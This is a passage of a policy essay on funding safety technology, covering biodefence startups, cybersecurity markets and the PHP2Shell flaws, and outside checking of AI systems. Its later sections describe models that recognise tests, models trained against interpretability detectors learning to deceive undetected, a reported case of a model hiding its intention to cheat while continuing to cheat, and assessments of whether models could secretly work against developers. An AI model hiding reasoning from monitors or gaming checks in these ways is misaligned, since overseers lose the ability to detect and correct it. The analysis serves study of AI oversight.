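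Subscriptions address the problem plazomicin had after approval by having a health service pay a fixed sum each year for access to an antibiotic, however little of it doctors use. The review *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* describes a British pilot that began in 2022 and paid up to £10 million a year for each of two drugs. Both drugs were already on sale and belonged to established companies, so the pilot shows that a health service can run such a scheme, but not that subscriptions lead anyone to develop a new drug.

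The size and timing of the payments matter. If a government had given Achaogen a single payment of $200 million on approval, the money would have covered about 13 months of losses at the 2018 rate, although the company could have cut its other research to make it last longer. For this reason, Wells and her co-authors warn that one-off payments may not be enough, and they want payments that carry small companies through the first years of sales. But £10 million a year from one country would not have saved Achaogen either. The United States is a large enough market to make a difference on its own. Darrow and Powers (2025) cite two bills, from 2020 and 2021, that would have set up American subscriptions, but Congress passed neither.

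A screening mandate creates demand without the government having to buy anything. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the United States require DNA suppliers to screen customers and sequences, and require safeguards on the machines laboratories use to make their own DNA. If every supplier has to screen, none can undercut the others by skipping it.

A mandate to screen DNA orders does not guarantee revenue for a startup, because nonprofits such as SecureDNA already offer free screening software. If the rule accepts any basic check, most suppliers would use the free tools. The Belfer report calls for a rule that considers what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles a known pathogen. This is harder to screen for and might leave room for a better product that customers pay for. Inspectors would then have to test the software with disguised orders, because otherwise suppliers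 would have no reason to choose the better product.

Investors would also have to believe the rule will last. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. A startup that had based its sales forecast on the 2024 policy would have had to redo it.

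### Biodefence companies with money from OpenAI

Two startups expect advances in AI to increase demand for biodefence, because AI could help an attacker design or make a pathogen. OpenAI has invested in both.

Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI, tests them in a laboratory and uses the results to improve the next designs. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had raised $36 million by September 2026, including a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, plans its first clinical trials in 2027, and hopes to cover coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later.

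Drugs that have not yet entered trials cannot be sold for some years, so until then Red Queen Bio needs investors, grants or paid partnerships. Influenza is a sensible first target because health services already pay to prevent it. Sales of drugs for later targets would depend much more on government stockpiles. The price per dose will matter for stockpiles, and the company's chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, says antibodies that bind more tightly work in smaller amounts.

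When the founders launched the company, they said they had not settled on a business model. They argued that government budgets could not grow as fast as AI, and were looking at ideas from catastrophe insurance. For example, an insurer might charge an AI developer less if somebody had already prepared drugs against the pathogens its models could help create, which would give the developer a financial reason to pay for the drugs. But this works only if AI developers have to carry such insurance or expect courts to hold them liable, and a small company cannot bring about either.

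Valthos sells software to governments and life science organisations, according to Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025). It raised $30 million in October 2025 from the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, and says its systems quickly identify biological sequences and help update medicines to match, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025) describes a nine-person company building an early warning system from air, wastewater and other data.

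Like Red Queen Bio, Valthos has not published its revenue, but its lobbying suggests that it hopes to sell to the American government. Legis1 (2026) reports that Valthos paid a firm $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to press for language on AI and biological threats in the annual defence bill, then ended the arrangement in June. Valthos could eventually sell to drug companies too, since they need to analyse sequences. That would make its income steadier, but might pull its engineers towards ordinary drug development.

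OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, has said the company would consider backing more startups of this kind (Seetharaman, 2025, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*). The money is useful, and OpenAI's own models may add to the danger, but investing is different from paying for the harm. OpenAI receives shares that could rise in value, chooses how much to spend and can stop at any time. It also gains a good answer for regulators who ask what it is doing about biological risk. The investment doesn't make OpenAI a customer, so the startups still need somebody to buy their products.

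Whether OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio creates a conflict of interest depends on the work. A clinical trial can show whether an antibody protects people from bird flu, regardless of who funded the antibody. But Red Queen Bio also works with leading AI developers to identify new biological threats, according to its law firm, Goodwin (2025). If the company found that an investor's model was unusually helpful to attackers, it could lose future funding by publishing the result, much as an auditor in Gujarat could lose a client by filing a strict report. Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, and its founders say its governance puts the mission ahead of any one partnership. A second group with no money from AI developers could check the company's threat assessments if that group had the same access to the models.

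### Public laboratories and public funds

In October 2026 the British government announced a nonprofit laboratory to do similar work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will first work on early detection of threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

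*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are contributing credits and services rather than cash. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models, and Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab cannot use credits to pay a biologist or run a clinical trial. The credits may also cost the donors much less than their face value. If a developer spends 40p to supply what it sells for £1, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. The credits are worth only as much to the lab as it would otherwise have spent on AI. The announcement gave no director, site or start date, and no indication of how many years the £100 million has to last.

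Because the lab has no shareholders, it can work on a detector or vaccine that would never repay a venture fund. But it does not solve Achaogen's problem, because a promising vaccine from the lab would still need a manufacturer and a buyer. The lab could help startups by testing their products or buying their services. It could also hurt them, because its first two tasks are close to what Valthos does, and a health agency may not pay for software if a public laboratory offers something similar for free.

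Philanthropists are another source of early money. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect a large increase in donations for biosecurity, and BlueDot Impact, which published their essay, gives seed grants to founders. Donors could pay for a first detector or a trial of cleaner air in schools, but few could fund a national monitoring system indefinitely.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to set standards and pay for monitoring, and private companies to compete to build and run the system. They propose a trust fund outside the annual budget process, with contracts of five to ten years and extra money released automatically when an outbreak passes a set threshold. A company with a ten-year contract could borrow to build laboratories, which it could not safely do on emergency funding. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consulted chief executives of the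 kind of companies that would gain from these contracts, but the fall in testing revenue after 2022 also supports making contracts longer.

The trust fund would also give matching grants to states and cities that buy monitoring services. A company could then have dozens of customers instead of one, so losing a single contract would not necessarily put it out of business. Congress would still have to create the fund, and a later Congress could shrink it.

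The report would also forbid some of the other ways a monitoring company might make money. Unless the law explicitly allowed it, nobody could resell the data commercially or use it for policing, immigration enforcement, or decisions about jobs and insurance. The report argues that communities will refuse to take part if they think the system is watching them. A company that accepted these limits would have fewer other buyers when public money ran short.

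## The market for cybersecurity

When criminals lock a company's files, the company itself loses sales and pays for the repairs, so it has a reason to buy protection every year, even if it has never been attacked. This makes cybersecurity the strongest case for venture funding among the three fields of safety technology.

### A market large enough for venture funds

The research firm Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on information security will reach $247.5 billion in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner (2025) estimated 2024 spending at $193 billion. The blog reports that services make up $93.5 billion of the 2026 total, which leaves about $154 billion for products.

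A $200 million fund looks for companies that could reach about $417 million in yearly revenue. That is less than 0.3 per cent of what the world spends on security products, but more than three times what the American government spent on wastewater monitoring in an average year of the boom.

Several venture-backed startups have grown far beyond that size and stayed independent. Palo Alto Networks, founded in 2005, had revenue of $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025, and Zscaler, founded in 2007, had $2.7 billion over the same period. CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, had about $4.8 billion in the year to January 2026. These companies are unusually successful, so their revenue is not typical of security startups.

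By most counts, venture investment in security startups was around $10 billion in 2024, roughly half its 2021 peak. One large sale can make up for many failed investments. In March 2026, Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company founded in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A 12 per cent stake at that price is worth $3.8 billion, more than six times the $600 million that a $200 million fund needs to triple its money.

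Products that protect AI systems are still a small part of the market. Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend almost $4.8 billion on them in 2027, 68.7 per cent more than in 2026. That implies spending of about $2.8 billion in 2026, or little more than 1 per cent of all security spending.

### Whether the products work

Rising sales are weak evidence that customers are safer, because buyers can rarely judge the quality of what they buy. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike's revenue still grew by about a fifth in its next full financial year. Customers may have decided that the product protected them well enough overall, or may have found switching too much trouble.

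National totals don't show whether security spending works either. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, a third more than the year before. But much of the loss came from investment fraud, and a firewall can't stop people from sending their savings to a swindler. Nobody knows how large the losses would have been with less spending on security.

Studies of particular safeguards are more useful. Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) estimated that it reduced the risk of a break-in by more than 99 per cent among Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the accounts, and customers who turned the feature on may have been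 more careful in other ways.

Insurance data give a much smaller figure. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Organisations that used multifactor authentication widely were about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident.

Both figures could be right, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted organisations. Suppose 30 per cent of a company's incidents begin with a stolen password and the rest begin in other ways, such as through an unpatched server. A product that blocks 99 per cent of the password attacks would reduce the company's incidents only by a factor of about 1.4, because it would leave the company exposed to the other kinds of attack.

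Of the safeguards in Marsh McLennan's data, hardening had the strongest association with fewer incidents. Hardening means turning off unneeded features and replacing unsafe default settings, and organisations that did this were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Much of that work is using existing software properly, so a startup may have little to sell. The figure likely exaggerates the effect, because an organisation with the staff to harden its systems probably has good staff elsewhere too.

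Random assignment deals with that problem, but security researchers seldom use it. In one large experiment, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. The researchers sent them ten fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away a password, and randomly assigned what training, if any, people saw after falling for one. On average, training lowered the failure rate by less than 2 percentage points. Many companies sell this kind of training, and many employers require it. The experiment measured mistakes with fake emails, though, not actual breaches.

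Some security products may give attackers a way in. The insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that policyholders with a certain type of internet-exposed Cisco firewall were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Companies with old, neglected equipment may have had other weaknesses, so this does not prove the firewalls were at fault.

Insurers are promising judges of security products because they lose money when a product they recommend fails. But they see only the companies that buy policies, and some insurers, including Coalition, sell their own security services.

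### Customers the market serves badly

Security has fixed costs that weigh most heavily on small firms. Suppose a firm with 20 employees has a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $100,000. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year. If security software and somebody to respond to its warnings cost $20,000 a year, the firm should not buy them, even if they would stop every attack. A firm 100 times larger might face an expected loss of $500,000 a year but pay only $200,000 for protection.

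Small firms get some security without buying it separately. A dentist who uses email from Google or Microsoft benefits from spam filters and security teams that no dental practice could afford. That protection doesn't cover the old computer that controls the X-ray machine.

Hospitals have more to lose from an attack, but patients bear much of the harm. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) used records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to compare hospitals hit by ransomware with others. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The estimate is based on fairly few attacks. If it is even roughly right, a hospital that weighs only its own repair bills and lost income will spend too little on security.

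Large companies can underspend for the same reason. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments across the United States. They got in through a remote access system that lacked multifactor authentication, a safeguard that had been on sale for years. The attack cost Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year, left hospitals and pharmacies unable to collect payments for weeks, and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

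Local governments pay for cybersecurity from budgets that voters would often rather spend on roads or schools. A national information-sharing centre used to give American states, cities and school districts free warnings and monitoring, largely at federal expense. Federal funding ended in September 2025, and the centre now charges for membership. The places least able to afford the fee are also likely to have the weakest defences.

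### PHP, which nearly everyone uses and few pay for

Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use for free, so they have no paying customers to cover the cost of security. PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 per cent of websites, is an extreme case. Its nonprofit foundation has one full-time employee, the director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

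The PHP Foundation (2026) reports that it received $730,534 in donations in 2025 and spent $784,376. The world spent about 270,000 times as much on information security, and the foundation's spending also had to cover new features. The number of sponsors fell substantially that year, to 536. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* lists the two largest donors as Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Together they have given $1.24 million since 2021.

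Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. The 2025 donations therefore came to about 14 cents per address.

In 2024 a German public body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a programmer paid by the foundation noticed signs of another. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker might be able to use this flaw to run their own code on the server, but nobody had yet worked out how.

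The security team drafted several fixes. One would have stopped some existing programs from working, another would have made it easier to knock websites offline, and a third would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes the delay to the decision process and a lack of resources, calling it "a structural failure". More money would have paid for more engineers to test the options, but might not have ended the disagreement.

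On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could take over a server this way. Calif's audit used an OpenAI model. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and two weeks later Wiz reported another way to exploit it. The nickname PHP2Shell covers this flaw and a second, related one.

Repairing the flaws took another ten weeks, and people eventually worked around the clock. The plan was to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the repair. Two days before the planned release, details began to spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

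The foundation also accuses Chainguard, a venture-backed company that supplies software with known flaws already fixed, of publishing the repair early. Attackers could then study it before most PHP users had it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. If the accusation is correct, Chainguard protected its customers a few hours sooner but put other PHP users at greater risk. Open Collective's list of donors shows that Chainguard has given $50,000 since October.

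Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline that day. How much damage followed is still unclear. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted" by 30 October. Five days later, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the attack as ravaging servers. In November, PHP's developers released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which remained from an incomplete patch in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

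Many sites will stay vulnerable because PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2. Greig reports that Cisco's security researchers estimate about half of vulnerable systems may never receive the patch.

Security companies did much unpaid work on PHP because finding a famous flaw is good advertising and knowing about it early helps them protect their customers. Maintaining PHP for the next ten years would bring them much less publicity. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. If 1,000 companies each gave $5,000 a year, the foundation would have more than six times what it spent in 2025, but each company would be better off leaving the others to pay.

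### AI developers as suppliers and competitors

Many security startups build their products on AI models from a few large developers, and those developers now sell security products too. OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches customers' code for flaws, in October 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude Code Security in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI is trying to build a substantial security business and has held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, a security auditing firm.

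A startup in this position pays its competitor for every job. Suppose it charges $100 to check a program and pays the developer $40 to use the model, which costs the developer $16 in computing. The startup has $60 left for staff and other costs. If the developer offers the same check for $50, it has $34 left after computing costs. The startup has only $10 left if it matches that price.

The developer also decides who gets its strongest models. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI restricts access to its security models but lets open-source projects use them through its free audit programme, Patch the Planet. Such limits can keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but they also mean that a startup could lose the model it depends on because a rival decides to restrict it.

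Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported the PHP flaw on the same day as OpenAI, which suggests that a smaller firm can still compete when it has access to the model. An investor might find this less reassuring, because a startup that only matches its supplier offers little that customers couldn't buy directly from the supplier.

Startups have better prospects where customers want more than an AI model alone provides. The PHP Foundation has used tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a startup can combine models from rival developers more easily than the developers can. A bank may also want an outside company to check code written by an AI developer's model. Many customers also need people who will repair a system at any hour, but this service is slow and expensive for a venture-backed company to expand.

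Free audits of open-source software take little business from startups, since most of these projects could never have paid for an audit. Free or very cheap audits for large companies would do more harm, because those customers provide the income that lets a startup also look for flaws in shared software.

The reply to these worries is that large AI developers can protect more systems than startups can, and faster. A single repair to PHP protects every site that installs it, while a startup protects its customers one by one. OpenAI led the coalition that responded to the flaws, and its *Patch the Planet* describes how partners such as the web security company Cloudflare prepared defences before the public announcement. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that AI found the flaws before attackers did. This is consistent with Barron's statement to Reuters that the foundation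 had no evidence of attacks before the flaws became public.

This argument is strong for finding flaws, which AI has made much quicker, but weaker for repairing them. Since July the PHP security team has published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Proposed changes to PHP's code have nearly doubled in a year, but the number of contributors has not. AI helps the team sort the reports, but people still make every decision and work on every repair.

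OpenAI has drawn up a five-stage plan for handling such discoveries, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). That should make leaks less likely, but maintainers also need money for the repairs. A grant from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security, pays for the foundation's new security team. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, announced that the grant would also pay for another programmer to help temporarily with the large number of reports.

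## The market for checking AI systems

The leading AI models are private, so the public can't download them and look for flaws as it can with PHP. For now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). Outsiders can test how a model behaves, examine its internals, or ask for technical proof of where or how it ran. The most likely customer for any of these checks is the company whose systems need checking.

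### Three products and who buys them

Behavioural testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record what it does. Outside testers have examined early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. They tested GPT-5 for scheming, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other things. Developers and donors each pay for some of this testing. Businesses that build on AI models also buy testing software from companies such as Promptfoo. A developer might want a lenient result because a bad one could delay a release, but a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it has no reason to want one.

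The law creates only modest demand for outside tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for outside evaluators in many cases. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

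Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" assessors, who work inside the developer with an employee's access. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but an embedded assessor needs the developer's permission and so depends more on the company it assesses.

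Interpretability tools look inside the model instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers search these for patterns that correspond to concepts or behaviours, such as making up a fact. In principle, such a tool could expose a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. AI developers, research institutes and hospitals all use these tools. A hospital might examine a model it bought from another company, while a developer might hire an interpretability company to check its own model. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifically requires interpretability tools.

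Hardware verification is the least developed of these markets. Lucid Computing, one of the startups Ralston cites, sells proof of where an AI computation takes place. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the signed reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A related method, confidential computing, makes the chip sign a record of the software it is running, and companies such as Opaque build products on it. Proving a large model's full training history is much harder and is still mostly a research problem.

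The natural customers for such proof are data-centre operators that have to convince others, perhaps a client whose data must stay in one country or an official who suspects chip smuggling. American export rules limit where advanced AI chips can go, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Even a legal requirement might bring a startup little business, because Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, announced its own optional location software in December 2025. Companies that sell DNA screening face similar competition from free screening tools.

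The operator pays for the check on itself, but it cannot weaken a check based on the speed of light by choosing a more lenient provider. However, it owns the machine and so has physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which let somebody with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract keys that confidential computing relies on. A hospital that rents a server from a well-known cloud company might accept that risk, but a government checking a rival's data centre probably would not.

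### Goodfire and the $5 billion approach

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, is the clearest evidence that investors will fund technology for checking AI systems. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced its first round in August 2024 and described the company as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". The company also hoped to reduce catastrophic risks.

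In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable and steerable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That brought the total it had raised to $207 million in 18 months. By then it was working with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

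That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Its executives reportedly saw more value in selling to several developers.

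If the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, the February investors owned 12 per cent of Goodfire. At $5 billion their stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what they had paid months earlier. Goodfire could refuse partly because its first outside investors had invested only about two years before. Their funds were probably in no hurry to sell, whereas a fund in its tenth year might have wanted the cash.

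It is less clear that demand for checking AI systems explains Goodfire's valuation. At six times revenue, a $5 billion company needs about $833 million in yearly sales, and a handful of AI developers are unlikely to spend that much on outside inspections. Buyers pay higher multiples for fast-growing AI companies, but the price still makes more sense if the same tools can help developers build better models. Goodfire also uses the tools for scientific research that doesn't involve checking whether an AI system is safe. With the company Prima Mente, it examined a model trained on biological data and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which could be very valuable to patients.

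### Training a model with the tool that inspects it

Goodfire said in its February announcement that it was "beginning to invest more energy into" training. Developers currently give a model large amounts of data and adjust it according to its results, often without knowing what it has learned. Goodfire wants to detect an unwanted behaviour inside the model and train directly against it, which it calls intentional design. It reports that this method halved one language model's hallucinations, or invented facts.

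The objection is that a model can stop setting off the detector either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Suppose a model deceives its user 100 times in 10,000 tasks, and an interpretability tool catches 95 of them. The developer then trains the model to stop setting off the tool. Over another 10,000 tasks, the model deceives its user 20 times and the tool catches 2. Deception has fallen by 80 per cent, which is a real improvement, but alarms have fallen by 98 per cent, and the tool now misses nine deceptions in ten. In a 2025 essay, Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique".

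Researchers at OpenAI found a similar problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The experiment monitored written reasoning rather than the model's internals, so it shows the danger is real but not how serious it would be with Goodfire's tools.

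Goodfire can fairly reply that ordinary training also teaches models things nobody intended, and that a more precise method could cause less damage. Developers could also make evasion harder by running the detector on a separate copy of the model that does not change during training, or by keeping a second detector out of training and testing whether it still works. If the second detector catches as large a share of planted deceptions after training as before, the critics' objection is much weaker for that model. If it catches a much smaller share, the developer has damaged its own means of checking the model.

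Goodfire proposed changing models from the start, so this is probably not mission drift in the ordinary sense. In the announcement, Deng promised tools to "understand, edit, and debug" models, compared the editing to brain surgery and said it could reduce the need for expensive retraining. The emphasis has since moved from helping developers understand finished models towards helping them make new ones. But Goodfire's stated purpose is broad enough to cover both, as well as most of its biology work. A company could keep to that purpose and still become less useful as an independent checker.

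### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, which included time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

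| Assessor | Legal form | Main sources of money | Subject of its work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Investors, philanthropists and customers | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Investors, including Anthropic, and customers | Monitoring and debugging training runs by reading model internals |
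| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Mainly donations | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". The team will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting human control. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to.

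Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public much less than an independent assessment would.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and see records of earlier tests. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI provides computing and office space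 but pays no fee.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's engineers, it could include this in the full report for OpenAI's overseers but could not tell the public. This is a serious gap, because embedded assessors are supposed to find dangers before release.

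Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the evidence for an unfavourable finding may be confidential, and readers would then have to take Apollo's word for it. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and both organisations can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. These rights are worth having because a report is more useful if it discloses that OpenAI refused to provide records than if it omits them without comment.

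If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so an outside arbitrator would be a stronger safeguard.

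Altman's promise of employee-like access is hard to reconcile with these terms, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which an employee with something worrying to report might not want.

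OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI was not legally required to start the programme, and even limited access should reveal things that tests of a released model would miss, but OpenAI can decline to renew it.

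### Conflicts of interest besides the fee

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. How well such rules work depends on which relationships they cover. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has large gaps.

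AEF-1 asks whether an evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the assessment. It does not ask about jobs that recently ended or offers of future jobs. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the correct answer to the question was still "No". Bak-Coleman also points to a METR researcher who contributed to a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving that company. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

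Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. A small shareholding does not prove that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI presumably knew about it. Still, Anthropic could gain if Goodfire published something embarrassing about OpenAI, while Goodfire might want to please OpenAI as a customer and possible acquirer. These opposing incentives don't necessarily cancel out.

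Apollo also sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, and is now assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a scheming model. Finding them weak might make businesses more interested in buying a monitor. Apollo might also avoid offending OpenAI if it hoped to sell monitoring to AI developers. These possibilities aren't evidence of bias, but they are reasons to separate the people who assess from the people who sell. Apollo's split between research and product teams helps, although the same managers run both.

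### Whether donations buy independence

METR has no investors who need an exit, so its work is a reasonable test of whether nonprofit funding makes a checker independent. In October 2026 it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

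METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor worried about its next contract would have been tempted to report only that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

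The review shows that a donor-funded assessor can criticise a leading developer strongly and in detail. The funding may not be the reason, since no company with investors reviewed the same report and METR's staff may be unusually willing to criticise. METR's November assessment also raised concerns by describing how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, even though one of the evaluators was discussing a job at the company. A conflict of interest therefore does not always produce a lenient report, but readers cannot know what evaluators without a conflict would have written.

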